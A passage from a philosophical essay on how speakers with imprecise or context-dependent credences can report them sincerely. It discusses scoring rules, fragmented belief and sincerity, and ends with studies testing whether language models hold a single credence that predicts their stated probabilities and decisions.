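The extra 1 makes a maximin speaker use the right end of their range. For the lower end, the expected loss at credence p is 1 + l² − 2pl, which is highest when p is lowest, so A calculates with 0.4. The loss is then 1 + l² − 0.8l, which is smallest when l is 0.4, so A reports 0.4. For the upper end, the extra loss comes when the claim is true, so A calculates with 0.7 and reports 0.7.

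This works only if A keeps the two losses separate. If A adds them together, the honest range has an expected total between 1.51 and 1.57, while "50 per cent" has a total of exactly 1.5. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore rank reports by the loss for one end and use the loss for the other only to break ties. This rule is strictly proper for speakers who follow maximin and for those who apply Levi's rule first and then maximin. But amounts of money cannot represent this ranking, because the smallest improvement at the end compared first has to outweigh any improvement at the other.

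Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prefer to drop the demand that the honest range be the only permitted report and require only that it be one of them. They add some modest conditions, such as that a speaker who is 0.99 confident of a truth can't become more accurate by widening this to a range from 0.9 to 0.99. Every measure that meets these conditions gives a range the same loss as some single number inside it.

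If the claim is true, the range's loss lies between the losses of its two ends, so it equals the loss of some number in the range. The same holds if the claim is false. These must be the same number, because otherwise some number between them would have a lower loss than the range in both cases or a higher loss in both, and the conditions rule this out. If the number is the midpoint, for instance, "0 to 100 per cent" always gets the same loss as "50 per cent". The rule therefore neither penalises nor rewards a speaker for giving an honest range instead of that number.

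### Accuracy and the rationality of ranges

Some philosophers hold that every rule of rational belief comes from the pursuit of accuracy. Joyce agrees, and also thinks that incomplete evidence calls for imprecise credences, but the theorem makes these two views hard to hold together. According to Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, Joyce responds by denying that a single number can measure the accuracy of a range. They reply that the same reasoning would undermine numerical measures of accuracy for exact credences too. For example, someone who is confident that it often rains in Seattle and that Munich is in northern Germany is accurate about the first and inaccurate about the second. How to combine the two into a single number depends on which matters more to us.

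They conclude that evidence, not accuracy, makes ranges rational. Suppose a historian knows that US President Chester Arthur wore mutton-chop whiskers, while someone else believes it only because they think every nineteenth-century president did. The two beliefs are equally accurate, but the historian has much better evidence. If the width of a credence reflects the strength of the evidence, credences of different widths can be equally accurate, and we shouldn't expect a measure of accuracy to distinguish them.

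Schoenfield (2017), in *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences*, argues that the pursuit of accuracy can't require your credence to be a range. Suppose you know only that a coin's chance of heads is between 0.05 and 0.95, and your credence spans those values. This range treats heads and tails alike, so it is equally accurate whichever way the coin lands. So is a credence of exactly 0.5. If either state were more accurate than the other when the coin lands heads, it would therefore also be more accurate when the coin lands tails, and the other could never be the right response to any evidence. Defenders of ranges think each state is sometimes right, so on their view neither can be more accurate. Accuracy then gives you no reason to prefer the range. This argument doesn't assume that a number can measure accuracy, so Joyce's response doesn't avoid it.

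Schoenfield adds that if a range is never less accurate, accuracy can't require a credence of 0.5 either, even for a coin you know to be fair. Anyone who thinks accuracy explains why credences should match known chances must therefore deny that ranges are ever permissible. But someone who thinks we should follow the evidence for reasons other than accuracy can accept the argument and still allow ranges.

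The philosopher John Norton raises a different objection, that the Brier rule itself rewards people without probabilistic credences for pretending to have them. A case from Seidenfeld and colleagues shows how this can happen. A speaker is 0.6 confident of a claim and 0.7 confident of its negation, which can't both be probabilities because they add up to 1.3. If the speaker reports these numbers honestly, the two Brier losses total 0.65 if the claim is true and 0.45 if it is false. Reporting 0.45 and 0.55 instead would reduce the totals to 0.605 and 0.405. De Finetti treated this kind of guaranteed reduction as a sign that the original credences were defective. Even if that is right, the rule gives the speaker a reason to report 0.45 for the claim whether or not their confidence changes. This is a serious objection to treating well-scored numbers as evidence of what a speaker thinks.

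### Grading the bets a speaker would accept

*Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek 2023) represents a speaker by the bets, or "gambles", the speaker finds desirable. A would pay up to 40p for a £1 sardine ticket, would sell one for 70p or more, and accepts neither side of the bet at prices in between. When someone opens the cupboard, A may turn out to have accepted bets that lost and failed to accept bets that would have won. Konek's rules add up the sizes of these two kinds of mistake. Whoever designs a rule chooses how heavily each kind counts, which determines whether the rule favours wide or narrow ranges.

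In a simple version of this approach, the bets are spread evenly over all prices, as in the Brier rule, and losing bets count 1.87 times as heavily as missed winning ones. No other report is then certain to beat "40 to 70 per cent". But that is also the best report for someone whose credence is exactly 0.555, so a listener can't tell whether the speaker's credence is a range or is exact and reported as a range because the rule penalises losing bets more heavily.

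Konek accepts that rules like this encourage tactical reports but doesn't think the tactics are always harmful. A forecaster who is too afraid of error may give uselessly wide ranges, and a rule that encourages narrower ones may elicit more information. Public health officials might instead want experts to report as if they feared false judgements more than they do. These are good reasons to use such a rule, but the reports would be useful because they departed from the speaker's state of mind. Konek's general method is also incomplete, since the construction for three possible outcomes depends on two unproved conjectures.

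Ranges for quantities are easier to grade. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the Delphi group collected forecasts of cases and deaths and graded them with the interval score, which Konek describes. For an interval meant to have an 80 per cent chance of containing the true figure, the loss is the width plus ten times the distance by which the interval misses. A modeller who predicts 100 to 200 deaths loses 100 if there are 150 deaths and 400 if there are 230. The score encourages modellers to leave a 10 per cent chance beyond each end, but it assumes that they have exact credences about where those ends are. It therefore rewards honest summaries of exact credences rather than reports of imprecise ones.

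### Grading a forecast by the decisions it supports

Fröhlich and Williamson (2024) say in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities* that a range of probabilities can describe the world instead of a speaker's mind. For example, the chance of unemployment may differ between regions, so no single probability fits everyone in the data. They score a forecast by the expected loss of someone who relies on it. That person chooses the action with the lowest worst-case expected loss across the forecast range. The score is that action's worst-case expected loss across the probabilities that actually generate the data.

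Under this scheme, a forecast that matches the actual range never scores worse than any other forecast. But for every decision problem, there is some actual range for which an exact number would score just as well, so the rule isn't strictly proper. The range has an advantage when the forecaster doesn't know what decision the forecast will inform, because any other forecast scores worse than the actual range in some decision problem.

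Fröhlich and Williamson explain calibration for ranges in terms of insurance. Suppose carrying an umbrella costs you £4 in inconvenience and getting wet costs you £10. Some days have a 20 per cent chance of rain and others 30 per cent, but you can't tell which are which. A forecaster says "20 to 30 per cent", and you leave the umbrella at home because the worst expected loss is only £3. The forecaster then offers to insure you for £3, which is exactly enough to cover the expected loss on the rainier days, so the forecast is calibrated. If the forecaster had said "25 per cent", you would also have left the umbrella at home, and the two forecasts would have scored the same. But the premium would have been £2.50, and the forecaster would have lost an average of 50p on each of the rainier days.

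Fröhlich and Williamson prove that the best-scoring forecast, which is also calibrated when probabilities are exact, may not be calibrated when they are ranges. They found a similar conflict when they trained simple models to predict whether people in the 50 US states had jobs. One method fitted a separate model to each state and reported the whole set of probabilities. Its test losses were 5 to 21 per cent higher than those of the best method, depending on the relative weights of the two kinds of error. But insurance premiums based on its forecasts were nearly always high enough to cover losses, while those based on some methods' exact probabilities were too low. A forecaster may therefore have to choose between ranges that people can trust and forecasts that lead to the best decisions.

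### Telling the forecaster how the listener will decide

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, trace the impossibility to indecision. The forecaster can't choose between reports because the forecaster's committee disagrees about them and has no way to settle the disagreement. In their scheme, the forecast's user tells the forecaster beforehand how the user will settle it, for example by averaging the committee's expected values or taking the worst one. The forecaster then receives a share of what the user gains from the decision.

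If the user announces the method in advance, the rule is proper but not strictly proper. For example, if A knows that the user will average the two ends, "55 per cent" leads to the same decision and score as "40 to 70 per cent". Singh and colleagues therefore have the user choose the method at random after hearing the report, and tell the forecaster only how likely each method is. Suppose the user picks a random point between the two ends that A reports, acts on that number, and scores A by its Brier loss. For each draw, A wants the user to act on the corresponding point in A's own range, which happens for every draw only if A reports both ends honestly. Averaged over the draws, the expected loss is 0.24 for the honest range and 0.2475 for "55 per cent".

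This makes honesty strictly best, but only if A judges each draw by the credence that the draw selects, which is near 0.7 when the user's random point is near the top of the range and near 0.4 when it is near the bottom. Suppose A instead compares the average penalty for each report. If there are sardines, the penalty is 0.21 for the honest range and 0.2025 for "55 per cent". If there are none, the penalties are 0.31 and 0.3025. "55 per cent" has the lower penalty either way, because random variation in the number increases the average squared error. The scheme therefore rewards an honest range only if the forecaster lets the user's random choice determine which credence to use, and a speaker who is really undecided has no obvious reason to do that.

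### Unrewarded reports and insincere ones

A's "40 to 70 per cent" is sincere because it matches A's state of mind, whether or not anyone can design a payment that encourages A to say it. The theorem is a problem for a listener who has only the payment to rely on, but it doesn't prevent a speaker who wants to be honest from reporting a range.

A scoring rule can reward the less sincere of two numbers. Suppose again that a gap of 0.2 or more between report and credence is significant. For the speaker whose credence spans 0.6 to 0.9, "75 per cent" is at most 0.15 from any value in the range, so it is sincere on every precise meaning of "credence". "60 per cent" is up to 0.3 away, so it is insincere on some of them, yet it has the lower worst-case loss under the Brier rule. A cautious speaker who cares about the score will therefore say "60 per cent", and a listener who doesn't know why will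 underestimate how likely the speaker thinks the claim is.

### Training a model on scored numbers

Suppose a developer asks a language model for percentages, grades them with the Brier rule, and adjusts the model to reduce its average loss. If the model gives the same number q to a group of claims, and a share f of them are true, the average loss for the group is f(1 − f) + (f − q)². Training therefore pushes q towards f, which improves calibration. This is a big improvement on right-or-wrong grading, which rewards guessing.

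The same push occurs whether or not the model has a credence. Under a strictly proper rule, a speaker who has an exact credence and wants a low expected loss will report that credence. Training does not depend on either condition, because it keeps whatever changes reduce the loss. A trained model's answer of "55 per cent" is some evidence about how often similar claims were true in training, but weak evidence that the model had a credence of 0.55 before it answered. Training with the Brier rule also does not teach a model to distinguish a fair coin from one of unknown bias, since "50 per cent" is the best single number for both.

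If the model could answer with ranges, the developer would again have to decide how heavily to penalize width. Too heavy a penalty would teach the model to replace every range with a single number, and too light a penalty would teach it to give ranges even when an exact number was appropriate. The dictionary-style ranking suits ordinary training poorly because, as Konek points out, standard methods need a loss with a gradient. The random scheme of Singh and colleagues would work no better if the developer averaged Brier losses over many random draws. Narrowing a range to its midpoint always reduces that average, so the model would learn to stop giving ranges.

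A developer can still score a model's single numbers and ask for a range separately, without grading its width. Checking whether the range is honest would then require evidence about the model's state that doesn't come from the score.

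## Credences that change with the context

Speaker B's credence in sardines, unlike A's, is always exact, but it changes with the topic of conversation even when the evidence stays the same. It is 0.7 when the topic is the neighbour's well-stocked kitchen and 0.4 when the topic is how few people still eat tinned fish. Some philosophers explain cases like B's by proposing that a person's beliefs are divided into fragments, each of which guides thought and action only in some contexts.

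### A street and a railway

In *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis says he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees, so the three beliefs can't all be true. The belief about the street belonged to one fragment of his beliefs and the belief about the railway to another, while both fragments included the belief that the two were roughly parallel. Once he put the fragments together, he came to think both ran roughly northeast–southwest.

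Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how someone with these beliefs would behave. If you ask him which way is north, he points across the street when he is on Nassau Street and along the track when he is on the train. Each answer makes sense if he is following a map of Princeton, but no single consistent map explains both. A contradictory map wouldn't explain them either, because he acts confidently on a consistent picture in each place, though the pictures differ, and not like someone who thinks the town is geometrically impossible. Egan borrows the philosopher Seth Yalcin's image of people steering by an atlas, where the page they use depends on where they are.

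This idea extends easily from belief to credence. Egan suggests representing a person by a set of pairs, each with a credence function and a type of context in which it guides the person. B then has one function that gives sardines 0.7, for conversations about the kitchen, and another that gives them 0.4, for conversations about tinned fish.

A's credal set could contain the same two functions, but A and B differ in how those functions determine their opinions. Lewis counts something among a person's beliefs if it is true according to at least one fragment. By that rule, "sardines are more likely than not" and "sardines are less likely than not" are both among B's opinions, although B never holds them together. A's committee requires unanimity, so A has neither opinion. Lewis accepts that this stricter rule is also a legitimate way to describe a divided body of beliefs, but it leaves out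 things the person would plainly affirm, including, in B's case, both of the numbers B gives.

### Information for some purposes and not others

Robert Stalnaker, who developed the idea of fragments alongside Lewis, argued that a person's actions can all be rational even if no single view of the world guides them all, as long as each is guided by some coherent view. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, model this idea by describing a person with an "access table", which lists the kinds of situation the person might face and the information available to them in each.

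One of their examples is a witness to a crime who confidently picks out men with thin, bearded faces in line-ups, but confidently describes a fat man with no beard to a police artist. The witness isn't unsure about the beard, because an unsure witness would hesitate. Saying that the witness is confused, or believes both things, is not enough, because the same would be true of a second witness who picked beardless men from line-ups and described a bearded man to the artist. Predicting what each witness would do requires knowing which belief they use for which task, and an access table records this.

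*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) represents a person with a table in which each row contains a credence function for a particular situation. Suppose someone is trying to think of an English word that ends in "MT". If the word "dreamt" has just come up, they are very confident that it fits. Otherwise, they have the same knowledge of spelling but can't use it, and their credence that such a word exists may be low. When making decisions, people should maximise expected value using the credence function for the situation they are in.

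By this rule, B should pay 60p for a £1 sardine ticket during a conversation about the kitchen, when the expected gain is 10p, but refuse it during a conversation about tinned fish, when the expected loss is 20p. Each choice is reasonable in its context, but together such choices can lose B money. B might buy a ticket for 65p in the kitchen conversation and sell it for 45p an hour later, losing 20p whatever is in the cupboard. Egan notes that philosophers have barely begun to work out which fragmented states are rational. Some fragmentation may be useful, because it can stop an unreliable belief from affecting everything else a person thinks.

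Saying only that B has one credence, which changes from 0.7 at noon to 0.4 at one o'clock, leaves out the lasting fact about B that explains both numbers. Elga and Rayo consider a similar proposal about a man named Jack, who can't remember the name of the person in apartment 23-H but can say at once where Beatrice Ogden lives. On this proposal, Jack acquires a belief about Beatrice's apartment only when someone mentions her name. They ask what it was about Jack beforehand that let him answer so easily. If the answer is "nothing", the account of his mind leaves out his memory. If the answer is a memory that he can recall in response to one question but not the other, the account again describes what he can use in which situations.

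### Belief relative to a question

Yalcin connects fragments to questions. In his model, as Elga and Rayo describe it, a question divides the possibilities by answer, and people believe things only relative to such a division. The model concerns outright belief, so it must be extended to describe B. One natural extension is to give B a separate set of probabilities for each question.

Suppose the talk of the kitchen leads B to ask whether it is well stocked. B is 80 per cent confident that it is, and thinks the chance of sardines is 80 per cent if it is and 30 per cent if it isn't. B's credence in sardines is then

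0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70.

The talk of tinned fish leads B to ask whether the neighbour eats it. B is evenly split, and thinks the chance of sardines is 75 per cent if she does and 5 per cent if she doesn't. This time the answer is

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.40.

Each calculation is coherent. But a single probability function would give the same result in both, because dividing up the possibilities differently doesn't change their total probability. B's credence is unstable because the probabilities B uses for one question are inconsistent with those B uses for the other. Making belief relative to questions does not by itself make a credence unstable.

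B has the same evidence in both conversations but may use different parts of it in each. Egan describes a friend who, after a power cut turned off the television, went upstairs to check email on a computer that ran on the same electricity. The friend knew how computers work but didn't apply that knowledge. Greco's *Fragmentation and Higher-Order Evidence* proposes that evidence, too, can be available for some tasks and not for others. If that is right, each of B's credences may be a sensible response to the evidence B is using at the time. A possible remedy is to remind B of the kitchen and of the unpopularity of tinned fish before asking for a number.

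### In-between belief

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Eric Schwitzgebel describes Juliet, who has studied the research on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is systematically racist in her unguarded reactions and her judgements of particular people. When she is hiring an office manager, the black applicants don't seem the brightest to her, even if they are. Schwitzgebel holds that it is not quite right to say either that Juliet believes in racial equality or that she doesn't. He calls this an in-between case of believing.

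The verdict follows from Schwitzgebel's view of belief. On this view, to believe something is to be disposed to act and react as if it were true, for example by saying it, planning on it and being surprised if it proves false. Consciously judging it true is only one of these dispositions. Juliet has some of them and lacks others.

Translating "in-between" as a credence of about 0.5 would misdescribe both Juliet and B. Juliet does not hesitate when she argues or when she reads job applications. B would pay 60p for the sardine ticket in one conversation and refuse in the other, whereas someone with a steady credence of 0.55 would refuse in any conversation.

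It would be better to extend the account by treating a credence of 0.7 as a cluster of dispositions, such as saying "about 70 per cent", paying up to 70p for the ticket, and being mildly surprised by an empty cupboard. B would have a credence of 0.7 to the extent that B had these dispositions across contexts, and B only partly has them. Neither "B's credence is 0.7" nor "B's credence is 0.4" would then be quite right, whereas in an access table each is correct for its own context. Schwitzgebel's account gives a more cautious description of what B believes overall but, on its own, is less useful for predicting what B will say next.

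### Are fragments real?

Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments only redescribes what it is supposed to explain. Like Lewis, Norby's main character, Magellan, has inconsistent beliefs about the streets in his town. According to the theory, Magellan will act on a belief when its fragment is active. But Norby can find no meaning for "active" except that the fragment's beliefs are guiding what Magellan does. The theory then amounts to the claim that Magellan will act on a belief when he is disposed to act on it, which is true but uninformative.

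Norby also doubts that fragments correspond to anything in psychology. A cue can bring up one memory without another even when the brain stores both in the same system. A picture of an octopus may remind you of facts about octopuses but not about spiders. If your beliefs about the two were inconsistent, you would behave like Magellan, even though both sets of beliefs came from the same memory system for animals. Norby thinks that if psychologists discovered exactly which cues bring up which beliefs, fragments would explain nothing further.

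Elga and Rayo reply that an access table describes what information a person can use, not how the brain stores it, just as ordinary decision theory describes people's credences but not how the brain produces them. For the table to be informative, its situations must be fine-grained enough to fit the person's behaviour but coarse enough to reveal a pattern. A table for B with a separate row for every past conversation would predict nothing. A table with two rows predicts that B will give a high number the next time someone mentions the neighbour's shelves, so it is wrong if B gives a low one.

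This answers the charge of emptiness but leaves open how coarse the rows should be, which Egan calls an urgent question for anyone who believes in fragments. The philosopher Schwarz considers these models a crude simplification, though more promising than some rival accounts of why people fail to see what follows from their beliefs. B's two rows are probably a crude simplification too, since a real speaker's credence might drift through many values as different thoughts came to mind.

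Norby also objects that fragmentation seems to imply only that believers will sometimes act as if the belief were true, which is also true of people who merely accept something for a limited purpose. If you talk about "the man with the gold tooth", I may go along with this to keep the conversation moving, although I know the tooth isn't gold. Similarly, a seller who talks up the neighbour's cupboard might say "70 per cent" only when selling tickets, and an access table could describe the seller and B in the same way. Lennertz's contrast between acceptance and belief helps to tell them apart. The seller can drop the number at will and has a different opinion all along, whereas B, in the kitchen conversation, has no other number in mind. An access table doesn't record this difference, so fragmentation needs some such addition to distinguish sincere speakers from insincere ones.

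### Telling an unstable credence from a range

Mahtani's betting argument in *Vagueness and Imprecise Credence* shows that A's numbers can vary too. A would say 0.5 every time for a fair coin, but can only pick a number for the sardines on a whim. So a questioner who hears "45 per cent" one day and "65 per cent" the next can't tell from the numbers whether the speaker is like A or like B.

But A's numbers vary at random within any one conversation, while B's depend on what the conversation is about. If you asked each of them many times in both settings, A's answers would be scattered in both, and B's would be near 70 per cent in one and near 40 in the other. When a language model's answers vary, the same check can help show whether they vary at random or with the wording of the prompt.

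The difference between the two is even clearer in the choices speakers make. The table shows how each speaker, and someone whose credence is always exactly 0.55, responds when offered a ticket that pays £1 if the neighbour has sardines.

| Price | A | B, talking about the kitchen | B, talking about tinned fish | Someone at exactly 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35p | buys | buys | buys | buys |
| 50p | undecided | buys | refuses | buys |
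| 60p | undecided | buys | refuses | refuses |
| 75p | refuses | refuses | refuses | refuses |

A is undecided at 50p and would still be undecided if the price fell to 49p. B is never undecided at these prices.

New evidence can also affect the two speakers differently. When A learns that the neighbour has no more than ten tins, every function in A's credal set changes. Egan argues that people with fragmented beliefs often update only some of their fragments, because if every fragment took in all new evidence, the fragments would gradually become alike. B might hear during a conversation about the kitchen that the neighbour has just been shopping, and move from 0.7 to 0.8 in that context, but still say "40 per cent" the next time tinned fish comes up.

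A speaker's credence can be both imprecise and dependent on context. Elga and Rayo (2021) allow a row of the table to contain a set of functions instead of one. Such a speaker's credence might span 0.6 to 0.8 in one context and 0.3 to 0.5 in another.

A report of just "40 to 70 per cent" doesn't distinguish between A, who has no exact credence, B, who has one at a time, and a speaker whose credence is 0.4 when talking about the kitchen and 0.7 when talking about tinned fish. B and the third speaker would make opposite bets in every conversation where the price was 50p.

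### Two guesses from one person

If B's credence depends on what B happens to have in mind, an average of B's answers might be a better guide to the facts than any one of them. In 2008, the psychologists Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested this with estimates of quantities. They asked 428 people eight questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then asked some people immediately, and the others three weeks later, to make a second, different guess at each answer. Nobody was told in advance that they would be asked again.

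The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess. When people made the second guess immediately, averaging helped about a tenth as much as averaging with another person's guess. When they made it three weeks later, it helped about a third as much, presumably because they had time to forget their first answer and think about the question afresh.

Part of this benefit is arithmetic. If the two guesses are x and y, the squared error of their average equals the average of their squared errors minus (x − y)²/4. If the true figure is 30 per cent, someone who guesses 20 and then 50 has squared errors of 100 and 400, while the average, 35, has a squared error of only 25. Someone who guesses 40 and then 60 has squared errors of 100 and 900, and their average has 400, which is worse than the first guess. Averaging two different guesses always gives a lower expected squared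 error than picking one of them at random, but it beats both guesses only when their errors partly cancel, as the experiment shows they often do.

Vul and Pashler took this as evidence that people's knowledge is a spread of possible answers and that each guess is a sample from it. The result also fits fragmented belief, since different facts about airports might come to mind three weeks later. It can't show which explanation is right, and it doesn't show that people's credences are unstable, because someone with one stable set of credences about the number of airports might still sample a different guess each time. In the immediate condition, people were also asked for a *different* second guess, which guaranteed some variation.

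The same arithmetic applies to B's credences. Under the Brier rule, "70 per cent" loses 0.09 if there are sardines and 0.49 if there are none, while "40 per cent" loses 0.36 and 0.16 respectively. Choosing between them at random gives an expected loss of 0.225 if there are sardines and 0.325 if there are none. "55 per cent" loses less in both cases, 0.2025 and 0.3025. So a listener who gets B's number from a randomly chosen conversation would do better with the average. This gives the listener a reason to calculate the average, but doesn't make it B's opinion.

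### Conscious judgement or underlying belief

The usual test of sincerity can fail when people are wrong about their own minds. Suppose Juliet says that all races are equally intelligent. She means it, but on an account that ties belief to action, she may not believe it.

The philosopher Michael Ridge proposes that speakers are sincere if they believe they are in the state of mind they believe their words express. Andreas Stokke proposes instead that a statement is insincere when it doesn't match the speaker's conscious attitudes. Juliet is sincere on both proposals, as long as she takes herself to believe what she says. Marsili cites Stokke, John Eriksson, and Chan and Kahane on speakers who are mistaken about their own beliefs. To deal with such speakers, Marsili requires that liars knowingly meet the conditions for insincerity.

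Philosophers disagree about what counts as Juliet's underlying belief. Intellectualists tie belief primarily to speech and conscious judgement, so they think people whose words and actions conflict believe what they say. Marley-Payne opposes this view in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*. If the intellectualists are right, Juliet's underlying belief matches her words after all, and the two standards of sincerity give the same result for her.

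Unlike Juliet's, B's credences can conflict even when B's words and actions agree. In the kitchen conversation, B says and thinks "70 per cent" and bets accordingly. The report therefore passes both a test based on conscious judgement and a test based on whatever guides B's actions at the time. It fails only if it has to match B's whole state of belief, including how B thinks and acts elsewhere.

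B's words and actions could also conflict at a single moment. Egan adapts Stalnaker's example of a shrewd but inarticulate chess player who plays expertly while sincerely giving classmates terrible advice, because different beliefs guide the moves and the advice. If B said "70 per cent" while quietly putting a tin of sardines in the shopping basket in case the neighbour had none, it would be unclear even which credence was active. Under Stokke's test, the relevant credence would still be the one B was conscious of.

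### The reports open to B

Suppose someone asks B about the sardines during a conversation about the neighbour's kitchen. B's credence is then 0.7, but B makes most decisions about sardines while at the supermarket, where B notices how few people buy tinned fish and acts on a credence of 0.4.

| B's report | Gap from B's credence now | Gap from B's credence in the supermarket | What a listener might wrongly conclude |
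|---|---|---|---|
| "70 per cent" | 0 | 0.3 | B would say the same in any conversation |
| "40 per cent" | 0.3 | 0 | B now thinks sardines are unlikely |
| "55 per cent" | 0.15 | 0.15 | B is 55 per cent confident |
| "40 to 70 per cent" | no single gap | no single gap | B has no exact credence |
| "70 when I think about her kitchen, 40 when I think about how few people eat tinned fish" | 0 | 0 | very little |

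If B has no idea that the number would be different in another conversation, "70 per cent" is sincere by Ridge's, Stokke's and Marsili's standards. B consciously holds that credence, believes that they hold it, and doesn't knowingly misstate anything. The listener may still get a misleading impression of how settled B's view is, but only because B lacks self-knowledge.

The case is different if B knows that the credence is unstable. "70 per cent" still matches B's conscious judgement, so B passes Stokke's test if the report conveys only how confident B is now. Ridge's test depends on what B believes the words express, so B fails it if B expects the listener to take "70 per cent" as a settled view and knows that it isn't one. This seems the right result if the listener will rely on the number later. A listener deciding whether to buy sardines before next week's dinner would surely feel misled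 to learn that B had expected to say "40 per cent" by the time they reached the shop.

"40 per cent" predicts what B will usually do, and on a view that ties belief to action, it may even be the better description of what B believes overall. But if B gives that answer without explanation during the conversation about the kitchen, it contradicts what B consciously thinks. B can avoid this by saying "I usually act as if it's 40 per cent", which is a report about B's habits.

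The average does surprisingly well by the usual test. If only a gap of 0.2 or more is significant, "70 per cent" and "40 per cent" each pass in only one context, while "55 per cent" passes in both, though it is wrong by 0.15 each time. Weighting the average by how often B is in each context would still give a figure that B never believes. If B spent three quarters of the time at 0.4 and a quarter at 0.7, for example, the weighted average would be 47.5 per cent. "If you averaged what I say on different days, you'd get about 55" would be accurate, and more useful to a listener who wants a single figure.

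Giving the spread is better than giving a single number because the listener learns that B might have said something else. However, it also makes B sound like A. B could correct this by adding "depending on how I look at it", but the listener still wouldn't know which way of looking at it produces which number.

Stating in full how the answer depends on context avoids these problems. It is also the only one of the five that gives the listener B's reasons, so a listener who knows that the neighbour loves tinned fish can ignore the lower number. But B has to know what drives the change, and people are often poor judges of that. If B had noticed only that the answers differed, B could honestly say "I said 70 yesterday and 40 this morning, and I don't know why."

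Giving the full statement may also change B's mind, because B has to think about the kitchen and the unpopularity of tinned fish together, perhaps for the first time. B may then settle on a new credence, as Lewis did about the street and the railway, and if so B should report the new one. It may fall outside the range of the old ones, because a neighbour who keeps a full kitchen but dislikes fish may be less likely to have sardines than B had ever thought.

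## Tests of whether a language model has one credence to report

A language model's answers, like speaker B's, can change from one conversation to the next. But researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times in fresh conversations, without any answer influencing the next. Several groups have used this approach to test whether a single degree of confidence explains what a model says and does.

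### What would count as a credence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that researchers who call a model 75 per cent confident generally mean it literally. These researchers can't just mean the probability of the next token, because they attribute confidence in claims about the world, such as claims about who directed a film. They also don't just mean that the number is useful, because many of them want to build honest models and know that a model could give well-calibrated numbers by imitating a well-calibrated person.

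If researchers mean it literally when they attribute credences to language models, their claims are false unless models have credences. Keeling and Street find it plausible that models do, but think the evidence is inconclusive. They take a credence to be an internal state that helps to cause behaviour, in models as in people. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether the statement it is processing is true, and such probes do better than chance. This suggests that the activity carries information about truth, but it doesn't establish that the model has beliefs or that any beliefs it has come in degrees.

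Even if models have credences, the usual methods may not measure them. When a model states its confidence, the number is a random draw from several it could have given. When researchers instead count how often a model repeats an answer, the result depends on settings they choose, such as the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. If "yes" has a probability of 0.75 and "no" has 0.25 at a temperature of 1, "yes" rises to 0.90 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.63 at a temperature of 2. It would be odd to say that the model's beliefs had changed. Keeling and Street suggest using the temperature from the model's training, typically 1, but they add that nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match a credence even then.

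The philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like. The representation should be accurate about which claims are true, cohere across related claims, work the same way across topics, and help produce the model's behavior.

Interpretationists use a standard for belief that doesn't depend on a model's internal states. In Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's version, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. Keeling and Street reject a purely behavioural definition of "credence", because a number that we merely derive from behaviour can't be one of the causes of that behaviour. So an interpretationist could settle whether a model has one credence by testing its behaviour, but Keeling and Street could treat the results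 only as evidence.

### Sixteen answers and one number

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well a single number per case predicts what a model does. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, it read part of a game in which players try to identify the werewolves among them, and judged whether one player was a werewolf. In the social science cases, it read a description of an experiment and judged which of two conditions would produce the higher average result.

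Each model answered 16 prompts about every case.

| Type of prompt | Number of prompts | Medical example |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1 | State the probability that the patient has the disease |
| Rating | 2 | Choose a phrase from "very unlikely" to "very likely", or one of five probability bands |
| Plain decision | 1 | Recommend screening or not |
| Decision with a threshold | 4 | Screen if the probability is at least 20 per cent |
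| Bet | 4 | Gain 4 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 if not |
| Decision with costs | 4 | Missing a case costs 4 times as much as screening a healthy patient |

The last three examples are equivalent for anyone who maximises expected value. If a wrong refusal is r times as bad as a wrong acceptance, they should accept when their credence is above 1/(r + 1), which is 0.2 when r is 4. Someone with a credence of 0.3 should therefore say yes to all three.

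Smolin and Wilder then fitted one value, z, to each case. They required a higher z always to make "yes" more likely, since otherwise a single number could encode almost any pattern of behaviour. For each decision, their formula is

log odds of "yes" = α + β × log odds of z,

where β is positive. If β is 3 and the model is evenly split when z is one third, it says yes 11 per cent of the time when z is 0.2 and 89 per cent of the time when z is 0.5. A larger β would make the switch sharper.

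Smolin and Wilder tested the formula on new cases by estimating z from the three probability and rating answers and using it to predict the 13 decisions. They also did the reverse. Their main measure, concordance, is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and z explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Fitting two numbers to each case instead of one made almost no difference.

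For the best models, the predictions also worked for a type of decision or a domain that Smolin and Wilder left out of the fitting. This is good evidence that z reflects something more general than habits of answering particular prompts.

They also tested how much of this predictive power came from the stated probability alone, and in the best models it was over 90 per cent. For example, if all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability would give about 0.86, which is 90 per cent of the improvement over guessing (0.50). So when one of these models says "30 per cent", the number agrees well with how it answers and decides elsewhere.

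Weaker models were more sensitive to framing. Smolin and Wilder calculated the value of z at which each model switched from no to yes. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they compared in detail, switched close to the instructed thresholds. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B switched further from them, and weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision. Smolin and Wilder conclude that weaker models may have degrees of belief that are not probabilities. If so, a weaker model's numbers are better evidence of which of two claims it is more confident of than of how confident it is.

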